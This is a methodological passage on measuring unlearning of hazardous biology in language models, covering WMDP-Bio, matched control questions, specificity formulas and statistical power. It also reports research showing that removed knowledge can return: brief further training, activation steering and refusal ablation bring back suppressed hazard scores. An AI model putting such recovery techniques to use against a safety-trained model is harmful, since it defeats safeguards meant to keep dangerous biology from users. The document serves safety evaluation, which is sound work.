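If hazardous and ordinary biology rest on the same knowledge, models that are better in general should also do better on WMDP-Bio. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*, a study of whether AI safety tests measure anything apart from general capability. They scored 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests, including MMLU and tests of mathematics and medicine. Each model's capability score was the weighted combination of these results on which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their rankings on other tests.

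The rank correlation for WMDP's biology questions was −87.5%. Ren and colleagues reversed the hazard scores so that higher meant safer, so the negative figure means that more capable models knew more hazardous biology. The correlation with training compute was stronger still, at −91.1%, across the 21 models for which they had an estimate. Two tests that they regard as measures of general capability, and that were not among the 12, had correlations of 77.7% (GPQA, graduate-level science questions) and 88.8% (QuALITY, a reading test). WMDP-Bio therefore followed general ability about as closely as these two tests did.

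*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in 12 commercial models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.5. The study gave each model 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry and classified 304 of them as specific to a hazard. The models ranked almost the same on those 304 as on the whole set, with a correlation of 0.93. This is limited evidence about biology because 265 of the 304 questions were on chemistry. The models also spanned more than three years of progress, so a few very weak and very strong ones could make the two rankings agree.

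Individual models fit the pattern too. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), two models built for programming scored 78.1% and 83.2% on WMDP-Bio, compared with about 86% for two general-purpose models. The programming models had therefore still learned most of what the test covers. AI Frontiers argues that virology is one science among others, so a model that reaches doctoral level in the others should reach it in virology. SecureBio, which publishes a dashboard of results from nine companies' models, reports that scores are still rising both in biology and in areas relevant to biosecurity.

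These correlations don't show that hazardous knowledge is inseparable from the rest. Taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but a child can learn a word without growing. Similarly, training larger models on more text improves almost every score at once. Few of the models in these comparisons had undergone any attempt to separate the two kinds of knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues tried, their weaker filter lowered the WMDP-Bio score by almost 12 points and left the overall MMLU score nearly unchanged, so the two scores don't always move together.

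Li and colleagues suggested that models scoring above some threshold on WMDP could go on to closer testing, for instance by biosecurity experts. Because WMDP scores correlate so strongly with general ability, such a threshold would mostly pick out generally capable models. A low score is informative when it is well below the scores of other models with similar general ability.

### Separation as a matter of degree

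Developers have to choose between removal methods that do very different amounts of damage, and a control can help them do so. This is true even if the sceptics are right that no removal is perfectly clean and that no control can certify one.

Wybitul and colleagues' results support this, although their study was not designed to compare methods. At the same level of forgetting, RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained knowledge as weight divergence did. Damage differed by at most about fourfold between the most and least entangled models. The choice of method therefore affected damage to distant subjects far more than the model's entanglement did.

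Chemistry provides a second piece of evidence. Li and colleagues removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, so their chemistry questions serve as a control made up of specialised material. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on them both before and after RMU. Yi-34B lost about three points and Mixtral-8x7B lost half a point. SSD, another method they tried on Zephyr, lowered the score to 33.8%. RMU can therefore remove one specialised subject and leave another intact, which is evidence against a strong version of the sceptical view. It is much less clear that any method can remove part of virology and leave the rest intact.

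The ranking of unlearning methods can depend on whether the benign control includes virology or only subjects that everyone wants a model to keep. Of the four methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr, RMU kept the highest score in college biology, nine points ahead of the next. On college biology and virology combined, it came third at 43.2%, behind SCRUB at 46.5% and LLMU at 45.2%. SCRUB and LLMU also removed less of the hazardous knowledge, so a fair ranking would compare methods at the same hazard score.

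Developers could handle the disputed questions by calculating the benign score twice, with and without virology. If one method scores higher both times at the same hazard score, people who disagree about virology can still agree on the method. If the methods' ranking changes, the choice depends on how much virology the model ought to know, and the developer should state its assumption.

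## Whether hazard and control questions are equally hard

Comparing a model's scores on the hazard and control questions is fair only if the two sets are about equally hard for the model. Otherwise, a treatment that damages all knowledge equally can appear to target hazardous knowledge.

Control questions hide damage to a model's knowledge if they are too easy or too hard. A model that answers 95% of them correctly usually knows those facts so well that a moderate disturbance won't change its answers. A model that scores 30% on a four-choice test can lose everything it knows about the subject and drop only five points, to the 25% expected from guessing. RMU left Zephyr-7B at 25.9% on virology, and a much harsher treatment would have produced about the same score.

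Differences in rarity could mislead in the same way as differences in difficulty, because hazard questions tend to ask about rarer facts than textbook questions do. The evidence that rare facts are lost first is mixed. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) cites earlier work in which models were less accurate about obscure people and things than about famous ones, and the gap remained in larger models. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), researchers made small models unlearn facts such as a person's employer. Accuracy on direct questions fell below 20% for both common and rare facts. But when the researchers tested the facts in the form of biographies, the model that had unlearned common facts remained considerably more accurate than the one that had unlearned rare facts.

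Both experiments concern either what a model already knows or what a developer tries to remove. Collateral damage may follow a different pattern. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, taught four models false facts, such as a new capital for France, and then retested each model on connected facts it had previously answered correctly. All four models made more errors on facts with popular answers, meaning answers shared with many other facts, than on facts with obscure answers. A control made up of well-known facts could therefore be more fragile than the hazard questions, at least when a model's knowledge is updated in this way.

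The scores that Li and colleagues published suggest that RMU does not destroy hard knowledge first. Before RMU, Zephyr scored lower on the chemistry questions and on college computer science (50.0%) than on WMDP-Bio. After RMU, its chemistry score had not fallen, and its computer science score had fallen by one point. If RMU destroyed hard knowledge first, those two scores should have fallen the most.

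### A formula for specificity

The share of the above-chance score that a model keeps is one minus the "share lost" calculated earlier for neighbouring subjects:

r = (score after − chance) ÷ (score before − chance)

An r of 1 means that the score held steady, and an r of 0 means that the model is down to guessing. Specificity is then

specificity = r for the control − r for the hazard

A perfect removal has a specificity of 1. A treatment that damages both kinds of knowledge equally has a specificity of 0, and a negative value means that the control lost the larger share. For Zephyr, the RMU scores give:

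- hazard: (31.2 − 25) ÷ (63.7 − 25) = 0.16
- college biology: (63.2 − 25) ÷ (68.1 − 25) = 0.89
- virology: (25.9 − 25) ÷ (52.4 − 25) = 0.03

With college biology as the control, specificity is 0.89 − 0.16 = +0.73. With virology as the control, it is 0.03 − 0.16 = −0.13. The other two models that Li and colleagues treated with RMU also have much lower specificity when virology is the control:

| Model | r, hazard | r, college biology | r, virology | Specificity, college biology | Specificity, virology |
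|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.03 | +0.73 | −0.13 |
| Yi-34B | 0.11 | 0.92 | −0.08 | +0.81 | −0.20 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.37 | +0.80 | +0.19 |

Yi's r for virology is negative because its score fell slightly below 25%, which is probably chance.

The formula relies on a simplified picture in which a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, then

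score = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

and so k = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75. Dividing k after treatment by k before it gives r, so r is the share of known answers that the model kept. This interpretation needs several assumptions:

- The model has no partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two options will guess right half the time, not a quarter.
- A model with no knowledge scores 25%. It will score more if the wording of the options gives the answer away.
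- The starting score is well above chance. If a model starts at 30%, one percentage point of noise changes r by 0.2.
- The same disturbance lowers r equally on both tests. This is true only if their questions are equally hard.

If errors in the answer keys are evenly spread, they leave r about the same but make it noisier. They shrink the gap between a knowledgeable model's score and chance by the same proportion before and after treatment.

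Methods can be compared fairly by specificity, as by raw scores, only when they remove similar amounts of hazardous knowledge. With virology as the control, SCRUB's specificity on Zephyr is +0.07, better than RMU's −0.13, but the model kept 49% of its above-chance hazard score after SCRUB.

### Three ways to match difficulty

The simplest way to match difficulty is by the accuracy of the untreated model. On that basis, college biology is a good match for WMDP-Bio on Zephyr, which scored 68.1% on college biology and 63.7% on WMDP-Bio. It is a worse match for stronger models such as GPT-4, which scored 93.9% and 82.2% in Li and colleagues' tests.

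Accuracy can be low for reasons other than difficulty. GPT-4 scored 83.4% on MMLU overall but 58.2% on virology, one point more than Yi. Introductory virology is unlikely to be that hard for a model that does so well on college biology, so the many faulty questions in the virology section are a more plausible explanation. Two question sets can also have the same average accuracy but different mixes of easy and hard questions. A model might score 62% because every question is moderately hard for it, or because half are trivial and it guesses at the rest. A mild disturbance would lower the first score much more than the second.

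Matching questions by human accuracy doesn't depend on any model's training, but it requires many answers. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of school exercises, used 1.7 million student responses to estimate the exercises' difficulty and left out any exercise with fewer than 50 responses. To get 50 answers to each WMDP-Bio question and to an equal number of control questions, a developer would need more than 127,000 answers from people with enough training to do better than guess. The match would also depend on who answered, since virologists would find the hazard questions easier than botanists would. And a fact that people struggle to remember, such as the name of a gene, may be easy for a model trained on a paper that mentions it.

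The third way is item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In the common two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The number a is the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The older Rasch model gives every question the same discrimination. For a four-choice test, one can add the guessing floor:

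P = 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This equation gives the distortion in specificity caused by unequal difficulty. Suppose a treatment lowers a model's ability by one unit in every subject, so its true specificity is zero, and let a = 1. If the model knows 95% of the control answers before treatment, its accuracy on the control falls from 96% to 91%, and r is 0.92. If it knows half the hazard answers before treatment, its accuracy on the hazard set falls from 63% to 45%, and r is 0.54. The formula then gives a specificity of +0.38 instead of zero.

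The distortion is much smaller for Zephyr, because college biology and WMDP-Bio were about equally hard for it. Assuming all the questions in each set are equally difficult, the same one-unit loss of ability would produce a false specificity of about +0.03 for Zephyr and +0.17 for GPT-4. A general loss of ability that lowered Zephyr's hazard score to 31.2% would have lowered its college biology score to about 33%, but the actual score was 63.2%. Unequal difficulty therefore explains almost none of RMU's +0.73. Developers who use college biology as a control for newer, stronger models need to recheck the difficulty gap, because it is likely to be wider for those models.

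Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, provide the largest set of difficulty estimates for MMLU. They fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 1,000 open models on all 14,042 questions. When they estimated difficulty separately for two random groups of 500 models, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99. These estimates are therefore very stable, and a developer could use them to choose control questions from MMLU.

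Judging difficulty from the questions themselves is much harder. Paquin and Jain gave a text encoder each question and its options, and its predictions accounted for only about 13% of the variation in difficulty. They tested only one small encoder, so the result doesn't establish their conclusion that no method can recover most of the difficulty from the text, but it should discourage matching questions by eye. The question's subject, out of 57, also accounted for only about 14%. Questions from the same subject can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, so matching by subject does little to match difficulty.

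A further problem is that difficulty estimates become unstable when discrimination is close to zero, because the calculation divides by it (*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, 2026). A question with a wrong answer key is likely to have low discrimination, since strong models that pick the right answer get no credit. Leaving such questions out helps with both problems.

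A single difficulty score for each question is also an average over models. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the Rasch model to cases where some questions favour particular models. It gives each model and each question a position in a shared space, and the distance between them affects the predicted chance of a correct answer. A model trained on an unusually large number of biomedical papers might score higher on WMDP-Bio than its overall ability would suggest. Two sets that are equally hard for a hundred other models could differ in difficulty for that one, so the developer should still check the untreated model's score on both.

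### How selection creates a false fall

A developer running that last check may be tempted to choose the control questions by looking at the model's own answers. This makes the control score fall after treatment even if the treatment removes nothing.

Suppose a developer wants 100 benign questions on which the model scores 64%, to match its hazard score. The model gets only 45% of the available specialised questions right, so the developer picks 64 that the model answered correctly and 36 that it answered wrongly. But a score of 45% on a four-choice test means that, of every 45 correct answers, about 27 came from knowledge and about 18 from guessing. Of the 64 correct answers in the new set, about 38 came from knowledge and about 26 from guessing.

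Now suppose the treatment removes no knowledge but changes the model enough that it guesses afresh. It still knows 38 answers, and it gets a quarter of the other 62 right by luck:

38 + 62 ÷ 4 ≈ 53

The control score falls from 64% to 53%, and r is 0.73, so the model seems to have lost more than a quarter of its benign knowledge. This is regression to the mean. If questions are chosen partly because the model guessed them correctly, it will, on average, guess fewer of them correctly the next time. A real treatment may leave many of the old guesses unchanged, so this selection could produce a drop of at most about 11 points.

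If the developer kept only the control questions that the model answered correctly, the removal of hazardous knowledge looks less specific than it is. If the developer filtered the hazard questions this way instead, the removal looks more effective than it is.

Zhang and colleagues selected facts this way, keeping only those the same model had answered correctly before the update. Their questions aren't multiple choice, so lucky guesses are rarer, but such guesses are probably more common when the answer is a popular one. A model that doesn't know which country a company comes from will sometimes be right if it answers "the United States". Some of the extra errors on popular facts could therefore come from guesses that were right before the update and wrong after it, rather than from lost knowledge.

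A developer can avoid the problem by using separate models to choose the questions. One model's lucky guesses do not carry over to another, so the treated model's first score is an unbiased baseline. The separate models should come from different families, since related models may make the same guesses. If no other models are available, the developer can choose the questions from one run and take the "before" score from a second run with the options in a different order. In the example above, the second run would give a score closer to 53%, and the mismatch with the hazard set would be obvious before treatment began.

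### When the options give the answer away

A question can also be easy because of how its writer worded the options. Question writers often add qualifications to make the correct answer precise, which makes it longer than the wrong ones. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. That is higher than any of the three RMU models scored.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave three language models, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B, the answer options without the questions. The models chose the correct answer 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so the models must have been responding to the same cues or using the same knowledge. The researchers removed the 405 questions and called the other 868 the robust subset.

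The subset is much closer to a test that a model can't pass by elimination. Calculated from the published figures, the three models' accuracy on the remaining 868 questions is between 27% and 34% when they see only the answer choices. But O'Brien and colleagues used those same models to decide which questions to remove, so the low figures are partly a result of the selection, and a model not used in the selection would probably do somewhat better.

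| WMDP-Bio questions | Number | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter | r, strong filter | r, weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Answerable without the question | 405 | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Robust subset | 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 0.53 | 0.49 |

On the full test, the weak filter seems to leave slightly more hazardous knowledge in the model than the strong filter. This apparent disadvantage comes from questions that other models could answer without reading them. On the robust subset, the weak filter leaves slightly less, though the difference is only seven answers.

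Those 405 questions still measure some knowledge. Removing biology papers from the training text lowered the score by 17 to 24 points, which would not have happened if the options alone were enough to answer them. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models sometimes work out from the options what the question must have been and then answer it, which takes knowledge. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks three models to guess the missing question as well as the answer. It counts a question as flawed only if the models answer correctly but guess a question that differs from the real one. This rule would probably have kept some of the 405.

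O'Brien and colleagues' second subset uses a different format, known as a cloze test. The researchers put each of the four options after the question separately, measure the probability the model assigns to it, adjust for length, and count the most probable option as the model's answer. This format can't be used for questions with options such as "all of the above", so they removed 197 questions and kept 1,076.

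The cloze subset of WMDP-Bio is much harder than the full set. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full set and 46.3% on the subset. The unfiltered model scored 36.3% on the subset, and the filtered models scored close to chance. This is good evidence that filtering worked, but the unfiltered model was only 11 points above chance, so its score had little room to fall.

The format also changes which safeguard looks better. Filtering did slightly better than circuit breaking on the cloze subset but slightly worse on multiple choice. One plausible reason is that a filtered model can still use cues in the answer options, whereas circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of the whole question, including those cues. If so, 25% is the right "chance" score for a circuit-broken model but too low for a filtered one.

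O'Brien and colleagues did not describe any similar screening for their benign controls, which they ran with the default settings of a standard testing program. Their main comparison is therefore between hazard questions without obvious shortcuts and MMLU questions that may have some. If many of the MMLU biology questions have shortcuts, the benign score will change little even when a model has lost some of the knowledge they test, and filtering will look more specific than it is.

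MMLU may well have fewer shortcuts than WMDP-Bio. Its questions come from student exams, and Balepur and colleagues found, among the 12 tests they checked, more flaws in those that crowdworkers or language models had written. Newer tests can also have shortcuts. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 34% accuracy on SuperGPQA from the options alone, where guessing would get 10%. Checking MMLU's biology questions would take little computation. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), which is about tests of video understanding, lists five rules that need no model: choose the longest option, the shortest, the one that shares most words with the question, the one least like the others, or the one most like them. Applying all five to both sets would show whether 25% is a fair baseline for each.

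O'Brien and colleagues did check a different problem with the format. Their filter might have removed practice exams along with the biology, making the filtered model worse at multiple-choice tests in general. They gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both models' scores on the robust subset rose by about two points, so lack of practice explains little of the gap between the models.

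Using the same format for hazard and control questions would not fully solve the problem, because some formats can reveal more damage to benign knowledge than others. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested unlearned models on retained facts in four formats. Fill-in-the-blank questions showed the most damage and multiple-choice questions the least, apparently because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. A multiple-choice control matched to WMDP-Bio makes the comparison fair but may understate the loss to someone who asks the model an ordinary question.

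### How many questions are enough

On the 144 college biology questions, RMU took Zephyr from 98 correct answers (68.1%) to 91 (63.2%). The standard error of the first score is

√(0.681 × 0.319 ÷ 144) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points

The second score has a standard error of 4.0 points. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 5.6 points, and only a fall of about 11 points would be clearly more than chance. By that standard, the actual fall of 4.9 points is not evidence of damage.

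But the model answered the same 144 questions both times, which gives researchers more information. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends McNemar's test for such cases. It ignores the questions whose result did not change and compares the number of answers lost (right before, wrong after) with the number gained:

(lost − gained)² ÷ (lost + gained)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If Zephyr lost seven answers and gained none, the value is 7, and the damage is probably real. If it lost 20 and gained 13, the value is 1.5, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The published percentages fit both cases. Anyone could find out which occurred by running the original and treated models on the 144 questions and comparing their answers one by one.

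Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with a test of similar size, 164 programming questions. The smallest difference that can be detected is 11 points with an unpaired comparison and 8 with a paired one. Averaging each model's results over repeated answers reduces the detectable difference to between 2 and 4 points. WMDP and MMLU scores usually come from the model's most probable answer letter, which doesn't vary between runs, so for these tests one would average over different orders of the options instead.

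The same uncertainty affects specificity. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of error of about ±0.25 for both of Zephyr's values, +0.73 for college biology and −0.13 for virology. RMU clearly spared college biology more than hazardous biology, but it is unclear whether it harmed virology more than the hazardous knowledge, because −0.13 is within the margin of error of zero. A paired analysis would probably narrow the range somewhat.

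These margins assume that the questions are independent. Models tend to lose the ability to answer questions based on the same paper or topic together, so a test with many such questions provides less information than its length suggests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for these clusters, for paired comparisons, and for choosing the size of a test in advance.

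### A design for a matched set

The following design is a construction from these principles, not a published protocol. It would produce a matched benign control for WMDP-Bio:

1. Biologists write about 1,500 harmless four-choice questions from research papers on specialised subjects, such as plant physiology or insect development. They choose papers of similar age and citation count to those behind WMDP-Bio, so that the facts are about equally rare in training text. Two experts confirm that each question is benign and has one correct answer.
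2. The writers keep the four options similar in length and style. They also follow a set of rules for exam questions, such as the 19 that Balepur and colleagues use.
3. The team runs the five simple rules and the test without questions on both the benign and the hazard sets. It applies the same criteria for removal to both.
4. At least 100 models from several families answer all the remaining questions. The panel excludes the model under test and its close relatives. It also excludes models whose developers say they filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, since those models would make the hazard questions look harder than they are.
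5. The team fits a single item response model, with a guessing floor, to both sets. It drops questions with very low discrimination.
6. It pairs each hazard question with the unused benign question closest to it in difficulty and discrimination, and discards hazard questions that have no close partner.
7. It fixes the list and tests it on a few new models, both weak and strong. If their average scores on the two halves differ by more than two or three points, the matching has failed and the team returns to step 5.
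8. Only then does it score the model under test, before and after treatment, with several orders of the options and in both multiple-choice and cloze form. It reports r for each half, the specificity with a margin of error, and the numbers of answers lost and gained.

The number of pairs depends on the smallest damage the developer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of size δ, the usual approximation for paired answers is

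n ≈ 7.84 × (c − δ²) ÷ δ²

where c is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction. If 15% of results change, detecting a fall of five points takes about 460 pairs. If only 10% change, about 310 are enough. Averaging over several orders of the options would reduce both numbers. WMDP-Bio has enough questions for this even after the team discards more than half of them.

A control set drawn from plant physiology would show whether a treatment removes specialised biology knowledge in general, but not whether it spares harmless virology closely related to the target. To test that, the team could build a second control set from benign virology questions, matched to the hazard questions for difficulty in the same way. The two control sets would then be equally hard, so any difference between their scores would come mainly from how close each subject is to the hazard.

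## Whether the scores show knowledge lost or only suppressed

A model can give a wrong answer about something it knows. A low score on the hazard or control questions can therefore mean either that a treatment removed knowledge from the model's weights or that it only suppressed the knowledge, leaving it in the weights but stopping the model from using it. This is true even when the two sets of questions are equally hard.

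Sometimes a model clearly still has the knowledge behind a low control score. The RMU model that Ling and colleagues tested failed MMLU questions when they followed a hazard question but could answer them when they were asked alone, so the hazard question was interfering. Zephyr's fall to chance on introductory virology is harder to classify, because it failed those questions even when they were asked alone.

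### Scores below chance and broken answers

A score far below chance suggests a problem other than missing knowledge. To do much worse than guessing, a model has to leave questions unanswered, favour a letter that is rarely correct, or avoid answers it recognises as correct.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024), an early black-box study, judged models mainly by their answers. Doshi and Stickland used RMU and LLMU to remove all of biology, as represented by Wikipedia articles, from two models. They then averaged accuracy over ten biology and medicine subjects in MMLU, including virology, and counted unanswered questions as wrong. Finally, they trained the models briefly on general web text.

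| Model and method | Original score | After unlearning | Accuracy on answered questions | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 47.2% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 38.6% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 57.2% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 34.2% | 69.5% |

After unlearning, the models answered only about 16% to 40% of the questions, a range calculated by dividing each model's score by its accuracy on the questions it answered. When they did answer, they were right more often than guessing would explain, so they clearly still knew some biology. They may have answered mainly the easy questions, so their accuracy on those questions doesn't show how much they knew about the rest.

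How a test treats unanswered questions also affects the hazard score. Doshi and Stickland tested the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released, and it scored 14.6% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 31.2% in Li and colleagues' own test. Unanswered questions probably explain much of the gap, since the model was right on 39.1% of those it answered. This problem doesn't arise in many later papers because they force a choice. *GROM*, for example, counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would write gibberish if it replied freely.

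A control can help explain a score below chance. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) compares unlearning methods over a series of removal requests. One method, O3, scored below chance on the material it was supposed to remove, and the paper attributes this to damage to the model's ability to handle multiple-choice questions. Scores on the retained subjects support that explanation. On social-science questions, O3 lost 20 percentage points, while most of the other methods lost around 15 and the paper's own method lost less than five.

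Incoherent text shows that a model can't handle a question, but not why, so it is a less reliable sign of suppression than it seems. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on text from which they had filtered medical content, in some cases word by word. These models had little medical knowledge to suppress, yet some of their answers to common health questions went round in circles or kept repeating one word, while others were fluent but false.

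Perplexity can mislead in a similar way. After Doshi and Stickland used LLMU to remove biology from Zephyr, the model's perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 7.9 to more than two billion, even though they had selected a version that scored above 50% on MMLU's non-biology subjects. Perplexity can rise this high when a model gives some words almost no probability, even if it could still use them correctly.

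Shilov and colleagues guarded against mistaking suppression for lost knowledge. After removing the biology knowledge, they fitted a correction to the model's overall tendency to produce each word before measuring its loss on biology. The correction would largely repair a model that merely avoided biology words, but it would do little for one that no longer knew how the words fitted together. It would be just as useful for checking losses on benign biology.

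### What later training reveals

Brief training on text that doesn't contain the tested facts can't teach a model those facts, so if the score recovers after such training, most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal comparison as a model retrained from scratch without the target material. That model never learned the material, so harmless training should not bring it back.

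O'Brien and colleagues came close to this comparison in *Deep Ignorance* by training their filtered and circuit-broken models further on Wikitext. Circuit breaking quickly became ineffective, while the filtered models' hazard scores stayed low. Since the filtered models did not learn the hazardous material from Wikitext, the circuit-broken models must have kept it from earlier training. Circuit breaking had suppressed knowledge that filtering had mostly prevented the models from learning. They also found that filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training on hazard-related papers as models given existing safeguards after training.

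How quickly a model recovers with further training also helps show whether knowledge was lost or only suppressed. When Rathi and Radford trained their models on medical text, the RMU model's loss fell steeply almost at once, while the filtered models' losses fell gradually. At the largest size, the most resistant filtered model needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered model, and a model trained with whole documents removed needed 1.5 times as much. The RMU model had started with a substantially higher loss on medicine than the filtered models, so anyone judging by the starting scores would have concluded that it had lost the most knowledge.

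*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) compares the treated model with the original after both have had the same further training:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after training ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same training

Giving the original model the same training controls for any general benefit from practice. A recovery rate near 1 means that the treatment removed little knowledge. But the formula doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 64% on a four-choice test, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 64, or 0.39.

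Further training brought accuracy close to its starting level for knowledge that models had acquired in their original training, including a version of WMDP. To test whether the unlearning methods had failed because they were trying to protect benign knowledge, the researchers made the unlearning stronger, until accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%. Further training still restored most of the forgotten answers. This is good evidence that a method can ruin the benign score and still leave the hazardous knowledge in place.

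A model's score can recover even if the lost knowledge hasn't returned. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false text about biological threats, the filtered models' hazard scores often rose, although the text should have made their answers worse. The researchers suspect that the text made the models more attuned to biology and so better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

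An August 2026 forum post, which is much weaker evidence than a reviewed paper, reports tests on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method. In one test, the writer altered a model's internal activations in a way aimed at the removed subject. This raised the RMU version's WMDP-Bio score from 28.0% to 53.9%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. A matched control alteration and several random ones produced no significant recovery, and MMLU scores stayed flat. The gain therefore came from something specific to the removed subject, not from disturbing the model in general.

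The writer then read a small sample of the answers that had changed. For two versions of the model, the written reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% and 47% of cases. Some of this incoherence came from the original unlearning. Even on questions the treated models had answered correctly throughout, their reasoning was contradictory 30% to 37% of the time, compared with about 7% for the untreated model. Another version gained almost 30 points on WMDP-Bio but wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so its higher score is poor evidence that it could use the knowledge.

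A score that fails to recover is also hard to interpret. In the same post, switching off one model's tendency to refuse requests restored none of its lost score, but the other two approaches restored much of it. A score that stays low after one test may therefore reflect the choice of test rather than lost knowledge.

### Biology supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether models could use hazardous biology they had not learned. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models took a closed-book version, with only the question, and an open-book version that included the abstract.

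The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered model. Filtering had kept facts out of the weights but left the models able to read a biology abstract and draw an answer from it. This weakens filtering as a safeguard, because a model connected to a search tool may find what the filter removed. The benefit is that a student or researcher can still give the model a paper on benign biology and ask about it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer could use this ability selectively, by giving only trusted users' models access to a database of dual-use material.

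Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them resist answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. A low score there can't be due to missing facts, so circuit breaking must interfere with how a model processes the subject.

An open-book test would also be a useful benign control. Suppose a treated model fails a question on how vaccines work. If it fails again when the prompt includes a paragraph containing the answer, the treatment is interfering with its use of biology. If it succeeds, it can still read and reason about the subject, so a missing fact is the more likely explanation for the first failure. The published open-book questions are about biological threats, so they can't distinguish these cases for harmless virology.

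### Testing whether the control score recovers

Researchers who train a model further to see whether hazardous knowledge returns could run the same test on the control. If brief harmless training restores the score on benign virology, the original treatment had suppressed benign knowledge too. If the score stays low, that knowledge is more likely to have gone. For either set of questions,

share recovered = (score after training − score after removal) ÷ (original score − score after removal)

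The comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same trained model and the training text contains neither set of answers. The original model should get the same training, in case it also improves.

Part of the evidence comes from an experiment in which Doshi and Stickland tried to remove all of biology, so their ten-subject score mostly measures benign knowledge. Training on web text recovered 91% of what RMU had apparently removed from Zephyr, and essentially all of the loss in the other three cases. A short run on general web text is very unlikely to have taught anatomy, genetics and virology from scratch, so the methods had mostly suppressed benign biology rather than erased it. But that experiment targeted benign biology deliberately. When they targeted hazardous knowledge instead, WMDP-Bio scores also returned to about their original level, but the published recovery table has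 no control scores.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) removed scientific abstracts and computer code, not biology, from the model Yi-6B. They measured accuracy on both the forget and retain sets before removal, after it, and after further training. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. WAGLE, in the last two rows, restricts the changes to the parameters that matter most.

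| Removal method | Further training on | Forget set: after removal → after training | Share recovered | Retain set: after removal → after training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, moderate | Forget set | 9.1 → 80.0 | 102% | 6.2 → 65.0 | 99% |
| Gradient ascent, aggressive | Forget set | 0.0 → 2.1 | 3% | 0.0 → 1.8 | 3% |
| NPO, aggressive | Forget set | 37.8 → 57.0 | 47% | 37.9 → 45.6 | 28% |
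| Gradient-based method with WAGLE | Part of the retain set | 37.8 → 46.9 | 22% | 55.9 → 58.3 | 25% |
| Gradient-based method with WAGLE, stronger | Unrelated text | 27.8 → 31.5 | 7% | 51.4 → 53.5 | 15% |

In the first row, the control score fell almost to zero and then recovered completely, although the further training used only the forget set, so the retained knowledge must have survived. Only the aggressive version of gradient ascent did lasting damage, although the scores after removal made it look as if both the moderate and aggressive versions had destroyed the model.

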